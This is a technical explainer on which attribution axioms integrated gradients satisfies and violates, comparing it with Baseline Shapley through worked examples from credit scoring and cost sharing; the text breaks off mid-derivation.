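# Which axioms integrated gradients satisfies and violates, and why the violations matter for feature attribution

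## What does integrated gradients compute, and what is an attribution axiom?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, its attribution, for its share of the prediction. Integrated gradients (IG) is one of the best-known methods for computing attributions in neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They defended it mainly by listing properties that an attribution method ought to have, which they called axioms, and proving that IG has them. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), which proposes a variant, still calls IG a "gold standard".

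Lenders, for example, may need such numbers to explain their decisions. In the United States, a lender that turns an applicant down must disclose its principal reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and a list of more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring model must therefore turn one score into a short, ranked list of features.

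This is easy with a simple scorecard. Logistic regression gives every feature a fixed weight, and *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) describes the standard industry procedure, called "points below maximum". It subtracts the applicant's value for each feature from the best possible value, multiplies the difference by the feature's weight and ranks the results. Suppose each missed payment lowers the score by 20 points. An applicant who has missed three payments has lost 60 points compared with the best possible value, which is no missed payments. The procedure works because the effect of a missed payment is the same whatever else is in the application. In a neural network, the effect of one more missed payment can depend on the applicant's income and on how many payments they had already missed, so there is no single weight to multiply by.

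### Baselines and gradients

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of n feature values and returns one number, such as a probability of default. The input being explained is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and the baseline x' is a reference input to compare it with. An attribution method takes f, x and x' and returns one number per feature. Usually these numbers add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness.

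Integrated gradients uses a baseline because blaming a feature for an outcome implies a comparison. Saying that missed payments caused a denial compares the application with one that had fewer missed payments. Similarly, the CFPB commentary allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. These averages are in effect two baselines, and they can produce different reasons for the same denial.

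Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black image as the baseline for image models and a vector of zeros for text models. They recommend a baseline whose own score is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the prediction itself. A credit model has no obvious equivalent of the black image. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see some advantage in this freedom, because a baseline that copies the applicant's own values for features they cannot change, such as age, limits the explanation to features they can change. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) cautions that zero or the average is not always a good baseline, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives one reason: with many features, the average may be a state that never occurs and is therefore unlike anything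 in the model's training data.

The other ingredient is the gradient, the list of the model's partial derivatives. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, the partial derivatives are the weights, so an obvious way to extend the scorecard procedure to a neural network is to multiply each partial derivative at the input being explained by that feature's change from the baseline.

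This fails even with one feature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and the only feature must be responsible. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero, and so is the attribution. This problem is called saturation. In a credit model, an applicant might have so many missed payments that one more would make no difference. That applicant would be told that missed payments had nothing to do with the denial.

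Gradients at the endpoint can also overstate the total change. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm that buys goods abroad and whose spending is the product of the quantity, the price and the exchange rate. The quantity goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's change by its gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The total is too high because each gradient uses the final values of the other two variables, so the sum counts growth that the variables produced jointly more than once.

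### Integrated gradients

IG replaces the gradient at one point with an average along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x' + t(x − x') ) dt

The point inside the brackets is the baseline at t = 0 and the input being explained at t = 1. In between, each feature has completed the same fraction t of its change from baseline to input. The integral is the average of the partial derivative along this path, and the factor in front is the feature's total change.

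In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the feature moves by 2, so the attribution is 1, the full change in the output. In the purchasing example, IG assigns about 8.6 to the quantity, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, for a total of 86.

As an example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and (2, 3) as the input being explained. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the input, and the points on the line between them are (2t, 3t) for t from 0 to 1.

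- The partial derivative for x₁ is x₂, which equals 3t on the line. Its average is 3/2, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives IG₁ = 3.
- The partial derivative for x₂ is x₁, which equals 2t on the line. Its average is 1, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives IG₂ = 3.

The two features receive equal attributions even though x₂ is larger, because neither produces any output without the other. Using the gradient at the input alone would have given 6 to each, which sums to twice the true total. The split depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), only x₂ changes, so it receives all 6. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function to show that two explanations of one prediction can disagree without either being wrong, because they are based on different comparisons.

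In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x' + (k/m)(x − x') )

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the change in output, and to use more steps if they don't. In the product example, m steps give each feature an attribution of 3 + 3/m. Twenty steps give 3.15, which is 5% too high, and 300 steps give 3.01. Developers would notice the error at 20 steps because the two attributions would total 6.3, while the output changed by 6.

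The method has some limits that more integration steps cannot fix. It needs a usable gradient, which rules out tree ensembles, whose output changes in jumps. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also points out that a straight line between two realistic inputs may pass through unrealistic ones, where the model's gradients may mean little.

### Baseline Shapley

The main alternative in what follows is Baseline Shapley (BShap), which needs no gradients. It adapts the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group of players achieves together. Begin with every feature at its baseline value. Switch the features to their input values one at a time, in some order, and record how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's attribution is its average change over all possible orders:

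BSᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their input values and all others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the features can switch in only two orders. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at 2 × 0 = 0, and then x₂ raises it to 6. If x₂ switches first, the output stays at 0 until x₁ raises it to 6. Each feature's average contribution is 3, the same as its IG attribution.

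That agreement comes from the choice of function. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree for all inputs and baselines only when the model is the sum of a multilinear function (no term raises a feature above the first power) and separate functions of single features. A trained neural network will rarely have this form. For example, the methods disagree on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two features, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so IG gives it the whole change of 1. BShap gives each feature 1/2, because whichever feature switches to its input value second raises the minimum from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

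They were less neutral about the amount of computation. An exact BShap calculation needs the model's output at 2ⁿ combinations of n features, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Even adding the features in a single order would take 10,000 calls to the model. Many of the combinations would also mix black pixels with real ones in ways unlike anything in the training data.

### What an axiom does

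Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because none of the experimental tests they considered could separate the effects of a bad attribution method from those of a badly behaved model or of the altered data. For example, when two methods disagree, one could alter the pixels to which each method gives the highest attributions and measure how far the model's score drops. But the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike the model's training data.

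An attribution axiom requires the attributions to have some property whenever the model, the input and the baseline meet some condition. For example, the Dummy axiom requires a feature's attribution to be zero if the model's output never depends on that feature. IG satisfies Dummy because the partial derivative for such a feature is zero everywhere, so its average along any line is also zero. This proof holds for every model to which IG applies, whatever the dataset.

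A single counterexample is enough to show that a method violates an axiom. One axiom requires that if the input and baseline differ in just one feature, and the outputs differ, then that feature's attribution is not zero. The ReLU function above shows that the gradient at the input violates this axiom, even though nobody would deploy such a function. A counterexample does not show how often the violation occurs in deployed models, or how large it is when it does.

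The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) regards none of the axioms as absolutely necessary. It observes that papers taking the axiomatic approach start from different axioms, and that each usually concludes that only its own method satisfies all of them. Sarpong and Commey view the axioms more favourably. They argue that choosing a method amounts to choosing which axioms to keep, and that stating the axioms at least makes this choice visible. On either view, proving that a method satisfies an axiom does not show that the axiom suits the application.

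### Where the axioms come from

Most of these axioms are older than the models. Economists and accountants have long had to divide the cost of a shared facility among its users. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that Shapley's axioms could serve as accounting conventions for assigning joint costs within a firm. An accountant, Shubik notes, wants the books to balance and every cost allocated, which is completeness under another name. Billera and Heath's *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982) later showed that exactly one procedure for setting per-unit costs has four desirable properties. In the 1990s, Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, compared methods for users who demand varying amounts, as opposed to simply taking part or not. Features also come in varying amounts, so the translation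 is direct:

| Cost sharing | Feature attribution |
|---|---|
| User | Feature |
| Amount the user demands | Feature's value, measured from the baseline |
| Total cost as a function of demands | Model |
| No demand from anyone | Baseline |
| User's share of the cost | Attribution |

Under this translation, IG is Aumann-Shapley pricing and BShap is the Shapley-Shubik method. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how both come from the same formula, which averages over random orders as before. BShap applies the formula to whole features, while IG first splits each feature (a user's demand, in the pricing version) into many small units and treats every unit as a separate player. As the units shrink, a typical random order looks more like all the demands growing together in proportion, which is the straight line that IG follows.

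Cost sharing starts from zero demand, and total cost never falls when someone demands more, whereas a model's baseline can be anywhere and its output can fall as a feature rises. Sundararajan and Najmi convert attribution problems into cost-sharing problems in two steps. First they measure each feature from its baseline, reversing the direction of any feature that lies below it, so that the problem starts at zero and no demand is negative. Then they add to the model a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls as demand rises. The attributions for the original model are those for the sum minus those for the linear function. This works for any method whose attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model, and do not depend on a feature's units or zero point, provided the model's derivatives are bounded. IG and BShap are both such methods, so theorems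 about cost shares also apply to them.

Some of the inherited axioms apply only to models that are monotone, as cost functions are. A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature, with all the others fixed, never lowers the output. For a smooth model, this means ∂f/∂xᵢ is never negative. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts default, whose output should never fall when the applicant has one more past-due payment. The product x₁x₂ is monotone in both features if neither can be negative, but when x₂ is −1, raising x₁ lowers the output. A monotone model can rise unevenly or not at all. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises until x reaches 1 and is flat beyond that.

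Monotonicity in this sense is a property of the model's output. Default risk may well rise with every missed payment, but the output of a network trained on default data can still dip somewhere unless its designers built in the constraint. A separate axiom is needed to say how attributions should behave when the output is monotone. One candidate is demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never decreases as a feature rises, raising that feature alone never lowers its attribution. The name comes from cost sharing, where the rising quantity is a user's demand.

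## Which standard axioms does integrated gradients satisfy, and do they single it out?

Sundararajan and colleagues did not include demand monotonicity among the axioms they listed in 2017. IG satisfies every axiom on their list and several that other researchers proposed later, and most of the proofs take only a line or two. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts IG to features that influence one another, still uses the list and reports that its method satisfies all but one of the axioms. It is harder to determine whether IG is the *only* method that satisfies these axioms, and the first published answer was wrong.

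### Completeness and sensitivity

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x'). Sundararajan and colleagues consider it especially desirable when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. If a customer's estimated premium is $120 above the baseline, the attributions should add up to $120.

To see why IG is complete, let h(t) be the model's output at the point x' + t(x − x') on the line. By the chain rule,

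h'(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x' + t(x − x') )

We integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x'). The right side becomes the sum of the IG attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues stated this result for any model that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that these conditions are too weak. First, some continuous functions, such as Cantor's staircase, rise from 0 to 1 although their slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Second, the model may not be differentiable along the line. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂, which includes every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas proved completeness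 for models that are Lipschitz continuous (there is a fixed limit on how fast the output can change) and differentiable at almost every point of the line. Common deep networks meet the first condition, so in practice only the second problem can occur.

A commenter on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends IG as a tool for studying the inside of neural networks, argued that no sensible method can achieve completeness and that it isn't needed. The author replied that numbers without some bound of this kind hardly seem like attributions.

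Nothing in the proof of completeness requires the line to be straight. Let γ(t) be any smooth route from the baseline to the input, possibly with corners. The formula

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ'(t) dt

also produces attributions that add up to f(x) − f(x'). Methods of this form are called path methods, and IG is the path method whose route is the straight line.

Sensitivity (a) requires a nonzero attribution for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. The gradient at the input failed this axiom in the ReLU example. IG satisfies it because the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ gives zero attribution to every unchanged feature, so by completeness the changed feature receives the whole difference in output.

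Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity (a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, pointed out that this holds for IG but not for every method. For example, take f = x₁(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), so that only x₁ differs and the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a path method first raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, and finally returns x₂ to 0. The output stays at 0 while x₁ moves and rises to 1 only when x₂ returns, so the method attributes 1 to x₂ and 0 to x₁. The attributions sum to the change in output, as completeness requires, but sensitivity (a) fails because the only feature that differs from the baseline gets no attribution. The implication does hold for monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

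Sensitivity (b) is another name for the Dummy axiom, which IG also satisfies.

### Implementation invariance and linearity

Two networks can have different weights, or even different architectures, and still give the same output for every input. Implementation invariance requires such networks to have the same attributions. Otherwise an explanation could depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. IG satisfies the axiom because it uses only the partial derivatives of f, which depend on the function and not on how a network computes it.

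Some well-known methods violate implementation invariance, giving different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi show this for Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer, using the product x₁x₂x₃ with all features at 1 and a baseline of zero. If the network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies by x₃, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If the network starts with x₂x₃, the half goes to x₁. IG gives each feature 1/3 in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues found similar failures in DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which also pass credit backwards through the layers. These methods replace derivatives with finite changes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

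In practice, two implementations of the same function can get different attributions when the path runs along a crease, where the function has no gradient. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. A programmer can write max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first version gives all the credit to x₂ and the second gives it all to x₁. The theorems exclude this case because IG is undefined there, but the software returns an answer without warning. This can happen when two features have the same value and the same baseline.

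Linearity requires the attributions for a·f + b·g to be a times those for f plus b times those for g. For example, if a lender's score is the average of two networks' outputs, each feature's attribution for the score should be the average of its attributions for the two networks. IG satisfies linearity because differentiation and integration are both linear. Linearity does not cover a nonlinear final step, such as converting a score into a probability, so attributions for the probability can differ from those for the score by more than a constant factor.

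### Symmetry, units and proportionality

Two features are symmetric in a model if swapping their values never changes the output, as with x₁ and x₂ in any function of x₁ + x₂. The symmetry axiom requires two such features to receive equal attributions if they also have equal input values and equal baselines. A method that always switches x₁ from its baseline to its input value before x₂ violates this axiom. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it gives x₂ all of the attribution. IG satisfies the axiom because the two features have equal values at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, so their partial derivatives have equal averages along it.

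Affine scale invariance means that a feature's unit and zero point do not affect its attribution. For example, it should not matter whether a model takes temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, provided the model is adjusted to match. A rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit, but the model's response per degree is 1.8 times smaller in Fahrenheit. IG multiplies these two quantities, so the attribution stays the same. Shifting the zero point also has no effect, because it does not change the difference between input and baseline.

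This protection does not extend to nonlinear changes of scale. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), IG gave 3 to each feature. If the dataset instead stores u = x₁² and the model takes the square root, the output is the same for every case, but IG gives 2 to the first feature and 4 to the second, because IG's straight path in u and x₂ is a curve in x₁ and x₂. BShap still gives 3 to each, because it uses each feature's value only at the two endpoints. Developers make this kind of choice when they decide whether to give a credit model income or the logarithm of income.

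Proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features, f(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₙ). IG satisfies this because every partial derivative equals G'(x₁ + … + xₙ), so all features have the same average derivative along the line from the baseline to the input. Their attributions differ only in the factor xᵢ.

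Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), where the output rises from 0 to 216. IG divides this 5 to 1, giving 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. BShap looks at the two orders:

- If x₁ switches first, it adds 5³ = 125, and x₂ then adds the remaining 91.
- If x₂ switches first, it adds 1³ = 1, and x₁ then adds 215.

The averages are 170 for x₁ and 46 for x₂. Suppose the features are an applicant's balances on two loans, in thousands of dollars, and the model uses only their total. IG assigns 36 per thousand dollars on either loan. BShap assigns 34 per thousand to the large loan and 46 per thousand to the small one, although the model does not distinguish between them.

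Sundararajan and Najmi call IG's answer here "a bit more principled", but the argument depends on the features being amounts of the same thing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, illustrate proportionality with investors who share a return that depends only on the total invested. They concede that the axiom at first looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. If a model adds a standardized age to a standardized income, it is less clear why each feature's credit should be proportional to its value.

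### The 2017 uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, citing Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing. They then claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that some methods that average attributions over several paths, including BShap, satisfy all the same axioms. So even their original argument singled out IG only among methods that use one path.

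Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the first step. Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs and assumes that the cost function is smooth and never falls as demand rises, that the baseline is zero, and that nobody's share is negative. A trained model's output can fall as a feature rises, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem does not apply directly.

Suppose the detour described above is applied to f = x₁x₂, again from (0, 0) to (1, 0). x₁ receives +1 because x₂ is at 1 while x₁ rises, and x₂ receives −1 when it then returns to 0. Within the unit square, this product never falls as either feature rises, so no monotone route, or average of monotone routes, could produce a negative attribution. Yet the detour method satisfies all four axioms in the first step. Friedman's theorem excludes such methods by requiring non-negative shares, but no axiom on the 2017 list excludes them.

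They repaired this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, the axiom requires every attribution to be zero or positive. IG satisfies it because xᵢ − x'ᵢ and the partial derivative then never have opposite signs. The corrected first step says that, for smooth models, the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages over monotone routes. The proof makes the model non-decreasing by adding a linear function, as Sundararajan and Najmi did, and then applies Friedman's theorem. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the result to networks with ReLU and max layers, provided that almost none of the routes spend time on creases.

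The uniqueness results of Sundararajan and Najmi had the same gap. They convert attribution problems into cost-sharing problems, which works for IG and BShap because both methods give valid cost shares for the converted problems. But a uniqueness theorem has to rule out every other method, and some of those might give negative shares. Requiring non-decreasing positivity closes this gap as well.

The corrected first step still leaves infinitely many methods. For example, IG puts all its weight on the straight line, while BShap spreads its weight equally over the n! paths that change one feature at a time. Lerma and Lucas showed that symmetry does not select the straight line from among the single paths, although it was supposed to. Symmetry only restricts the path for two features that have the same input value and the same baseline, so when these values differ, the path can take almost any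 shape.

In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example for features between 0 and 1. With a zero baseline, feature i follows the route

γᵢ(t) = xᵢ × t^(xᵢ²)

If two features have equal values, they move together along the path, so the method satisfies symmetry. At (1, 1/2), however, the second feature moves ahead of the first. The product x₁x₂ equals 1/2 at this point, and the path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, whereas IG gives 0.25 to each. The method also satisfies a stronger form of symmetry, which requires that swapping the values of two symmetric features swaps their attributions.

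Nobody proposes using this path. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines without some justification. But people do use other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a method that chooses its path adaptively to reduce noise in the attributions, and includes a proof that the method gives symmetric features equal attributions if they have equal values all along the path. Preserving symmetry is therefore not a reason to prefer IG to every such alternative.

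Sarpong and Commey (2026) still report that the 2017 axioms single out IG, although that claim has been corrected. Apollo Research's post also relies on Friedman's theorem for its first step, without adding non-decreasing positivity. It replaces symmetry with the requirement that, if a hidden layer's axes are rotated so that its whole activation vector lies along one axis, that axis should receive all the attribution. This is reasonable for hidden layers, which have no preferred axes, but harder to justify for the inputs of a credit model, where a rotated axis would be a mixture of, say, age and income.

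### Four sets of axioms that do single it out

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn collected four ways to characterize IG, meaning four lists of properties that only IG satisfies:

| Methods considered | Properties that only IG satisfies together |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
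| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, Dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All baseline methods, for analytic models | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations |

The first result repairs the 2017 claim about symmetry. Under affine scale invariance, every feature can be rescaled so that its baseline is 0 and its input value is 1, so the path must have the same shape for every input. The features then have equal endpoints, so symmetry applies to every pair. Any path on which two rescaled features differ at some point would violate symmetry for some symmetric model, which leaves only the straight line. The path in the counterexample violates affine scale invariance. If x₂ is measured in units half as large, the input (1, 1/2) becomes (1, 1), and the attributions change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

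The second result does not assume a path. It rules out BShap because BShap fails proportionality, the only axiom on the list that it fails. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer IG to BShap unless one has a reason to want proportionality.

The third result uses symmetric monotonicity, an axiom that H. Peyton Young had used in 1985 for the corresponding cost-sharing method. It compares attributions per unit of change, that is, each attribution divided by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Let f and g be two models, and let i and j be two features whose values differ from their baselines. The models can be the same, and so can the features. The axiom states:

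If ∂f/∂xᵢ (z) ≤ ∂g/∂xⱼ (z) at every point z in the box between baseline and input, then Aᵢ(f) / (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ≤ Aⱼ(g) / (xⱼ − x'ⱼ).

The axiom also requires a feature that equals its baseline to receive zero attribution. When i = j, it reduces to the axiom Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call monotonicity, which compares one feature's attributions per unit in two models.

IG satisfies symmetric monotonicity almost by definition, because its attribution per unit is the average partial derivative along the line. If one derivative is never larger than another, its average can't be larger either. BShap violates the axiom in the cube example, where the two features have identical partial derivatives but BShap gives them attributions per unit of 34 and 46. Symmetric monotonicity also implies proportionality, because when a model depends only on the sum of its features, all the partial derivatives are equal,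 so the attributions per unit must be equal too.

The product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) shows how these axioms determine the attributions. Its partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is also the partial derivative of another model, x₂²/2, with respect to x₂. Only x₂ matters in that second model, so Dummy and completeness give x₂ the whole output of 4.5, or 1.5 per unit of change. Symmetric monotonicity then requires x₁ to receive 1.5 per unit in the product. Since x₁ changes by 2, its attribution is 3, as in IG. The full proof extends this argument to all products of powers, then to polynomials by linearity, and finally to analytic models (smooth functions that equal their own Taylor series near each point) by approximation. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the axiom using slopes over small finite steps.

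The first condition in the fourth result is that, when the baseline is zero, attributions for a product of powers are proportional to the powers. For the model x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, whereas BShap gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's division equitable and the equal one naive, given the structure of the function. There is also a case for equal division, since setting either feature to zero makes the output zero. The second condition is that the attributions for a model's Taylor approximations converge to those for the model itself. The theorem does not list linearity, but without it a rule for single products would not determine the attributions for sums of products.

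### Axioms outside the list

Under each of these theorems, IG is the only method that satisfies a particular list of axioms. The theorem doesn't determine whether IG satisfies an axiom that is neither on the list nor implied by it. For example, an axiom could require attributions to stay the same when a dataset stores the square of a positive feature instead of the feature itself. IG violates this axiom and BShap satisfies it, which is consistent with all four characterizations of IG.

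Under a uniqueness theorem, only IG satisfies the listed axioms, so if IG violates a further axiom, no method can satisfy them all. Anyone who wants the further axiom has to give up at least one on the list.

BShap also has a uniqueness theorem, based on a list of axioms that includes demand monotonicity. The choice between IG and BShap therefore depends on which list suits the application, and the theorems do not establish this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly think the more distinctive axioms indicate where IG is preferable, and they expect that other properties, suited to other contexts, may rule it out.

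Demand monotonicity is easy to confuse with symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity compares models or features while keeping the input and the baseline fixed, whereas demand monotonicity raises one feature of the input while keeping the model and the baseline fixed. Raising a feature also moves the line along which IG averages the gradient, and symmetric monotonicity doesn't restrict how the attribution changes when that line moves.

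## If a model rises with a feature, does the feature's attribution rise too?

Two axioms apply to a model whose output never falls as a feature rises. Average individual monotonicity requires that a feature above its baseline never get a negative attribution. Demand monotonicity requires that raising the feature further never lower its attribution. IG satisfies the first axiom but violates the second.

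Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default, the prediction never falls as missed payments rise, and the baseline is an applicant with no missed payments. Under average individual monotonicity, missed payments can never count in the applicant's favour. Under demand monotonicity, if the applicant misses one more payment and nothing else changes, the risk attributed to missed payments cannot go down. Chen argues for demand monotonicity on the basis that the extra missed payment caused the change.

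When ∂f/∂xᵢ is never negative, the two axioms require different things of the attribution Aᵢ:

- Average individual monotonicity: Aᵢ ≥ 0 whenever xᵢ ≥ x'ᵢ.
- Demand monotonicity: ∂Aᵢ/∂xᵢ ≥ 0.

The derivative in the second line measures how feature i's attribution changes as the explained input's value for that feature rises, with the baseline and all other features fixed. For attributions that change in jumps and have no derivative, demand monotonicity requires the attribution at xᵢ + c to be at least as large as the attribution at xᵢ, for every positive c.

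If the output never rises with a feature, as when higher income lowers predicted risk, the requirements are reversed. When the feature is above its baseline, its attribution must be zero or negative, and raising the feature must never increase its attribution. For a linear attribution method, this is the same axiom applied to −f.

### The sign of the attribution

IG satisfies this property because IGᵢ is the feature's change, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from the baseline to the input. If neither factor is negative, neither is the product. This holds whether the other features lie above or below their baselines, and whether the model rises or falls with them.

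Developers can also use the proof to test a model. If IG assigns a negative attribution to a feature that lies above its baseline, then ∂f/∂xᵢ must be negative somewhere on the line, so the model is not monotone in that feature. A positive attribution does not prove that the model is monotone, because ∂f/∂xᵢ may be negative on part of the line and still be positive on average.

Average individual monotonicity resembles non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added to the 2017 list, but it covers more models, because the output has to be monotone in only one feature and not in all of them. For methods that satisfy linearity and Dummy, however, the weaker axiom implies the stronger one, at least for smooth models with bounded derivatives:

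1. Take a model that never falls as feature i rises from its baseline, but may fall as other features move towards their input values.
2. Add a linear function of the other features, steep enough that the sum never falls as any feature moves towards its input value. By non-decreasing positivity, feature i's attribution for the sum is not negative.
3. The added function does not depend on feature i, so by Dummy it contributes nothing to that feature's attribution. By linearity, the attribution for the original model is the same as for the sum, and therefore not negative either.

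So every method that averages over monotone routes gets the sign right, including both IG and BShap.

With some well-known methods, a feature's attribution can fall even though the model's output rises with that feature. Sundararajan and Najmi examine a version of the Shapley value that has no baseline. When only some features are known, it averages the model's output over the training examples that match the explained input on those features. They apply it to the linear model 100x + y and a dataset of three equally common examples, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the attribution for y falls from about 16.1 to −7.9.

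The cause is a correlation in the data. The model's average output is 67.3 over all three examples but only 51 over the two where y is 1, because one of those has x = 0. Learning that y is 1 therefore lowers the expected output, even though increasing y always raises the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such attributions may lead readers to conclude wrongly that the model is not monotone. This cannot happen with IG, because it never uses the training data.

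### The growth of the attribution

Demand monotonicity implies average individual monotonicity for any method that gives zero attribution to a feature at its baseline value. The attribution starts at zero and never falls as the feature rises, so it can't become negative. Chen states this implication for all attribution methods, but the proof only covers inputs in which a single feature differs from the baseline. The general case also requires the zero-at-baseline condition, which both IG and BShap meet.

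BShap satisfies demand monotonicity. Its attribution for feature i is a weighted average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their input values and the rest are at baseline. Raising xᵢ doesn't change v(S), because feature i is at baseline there, and it can't lower v(S ∪ {i}), because the model never decreases as feature i rises. None of the differences decreases, so their average can't decrease.

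No such argument works for IG, because raising xᵢ moves the line along which IG averages the gradient. Completeness does not help, since it only fixes the sum of the attributions. If the output rises by 0.4, that sum must also rise by 0.4, but the changed feature's attribution could fall by 0.1 while the others rise by a total of 0.5.

IG's attribution is zero when the feature is at its baseline and, because its sign is correct, never negative above it. It therefore has to rise before it can fall. In the following three examples, it rises and then falls.

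### A feature that rises while its attribution shrinks

The first example, which Chen takes from Friedman and Moulin, is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)

with a baseline of (0, 0), where the output is set to 0. One way to picture it is as the time two people need to paint a room together if they would need x₁ and x₂ hours alone. If both would need an hour alone, they finish in half an hour. If either person becomes slower, the job never gets done sooner, so the function is monotone in both features.

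The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)². Doubling both features leaves this fraction unchanged, so it has the same value at every point on a straight line from the origin. The average along the line is therefore that value, and

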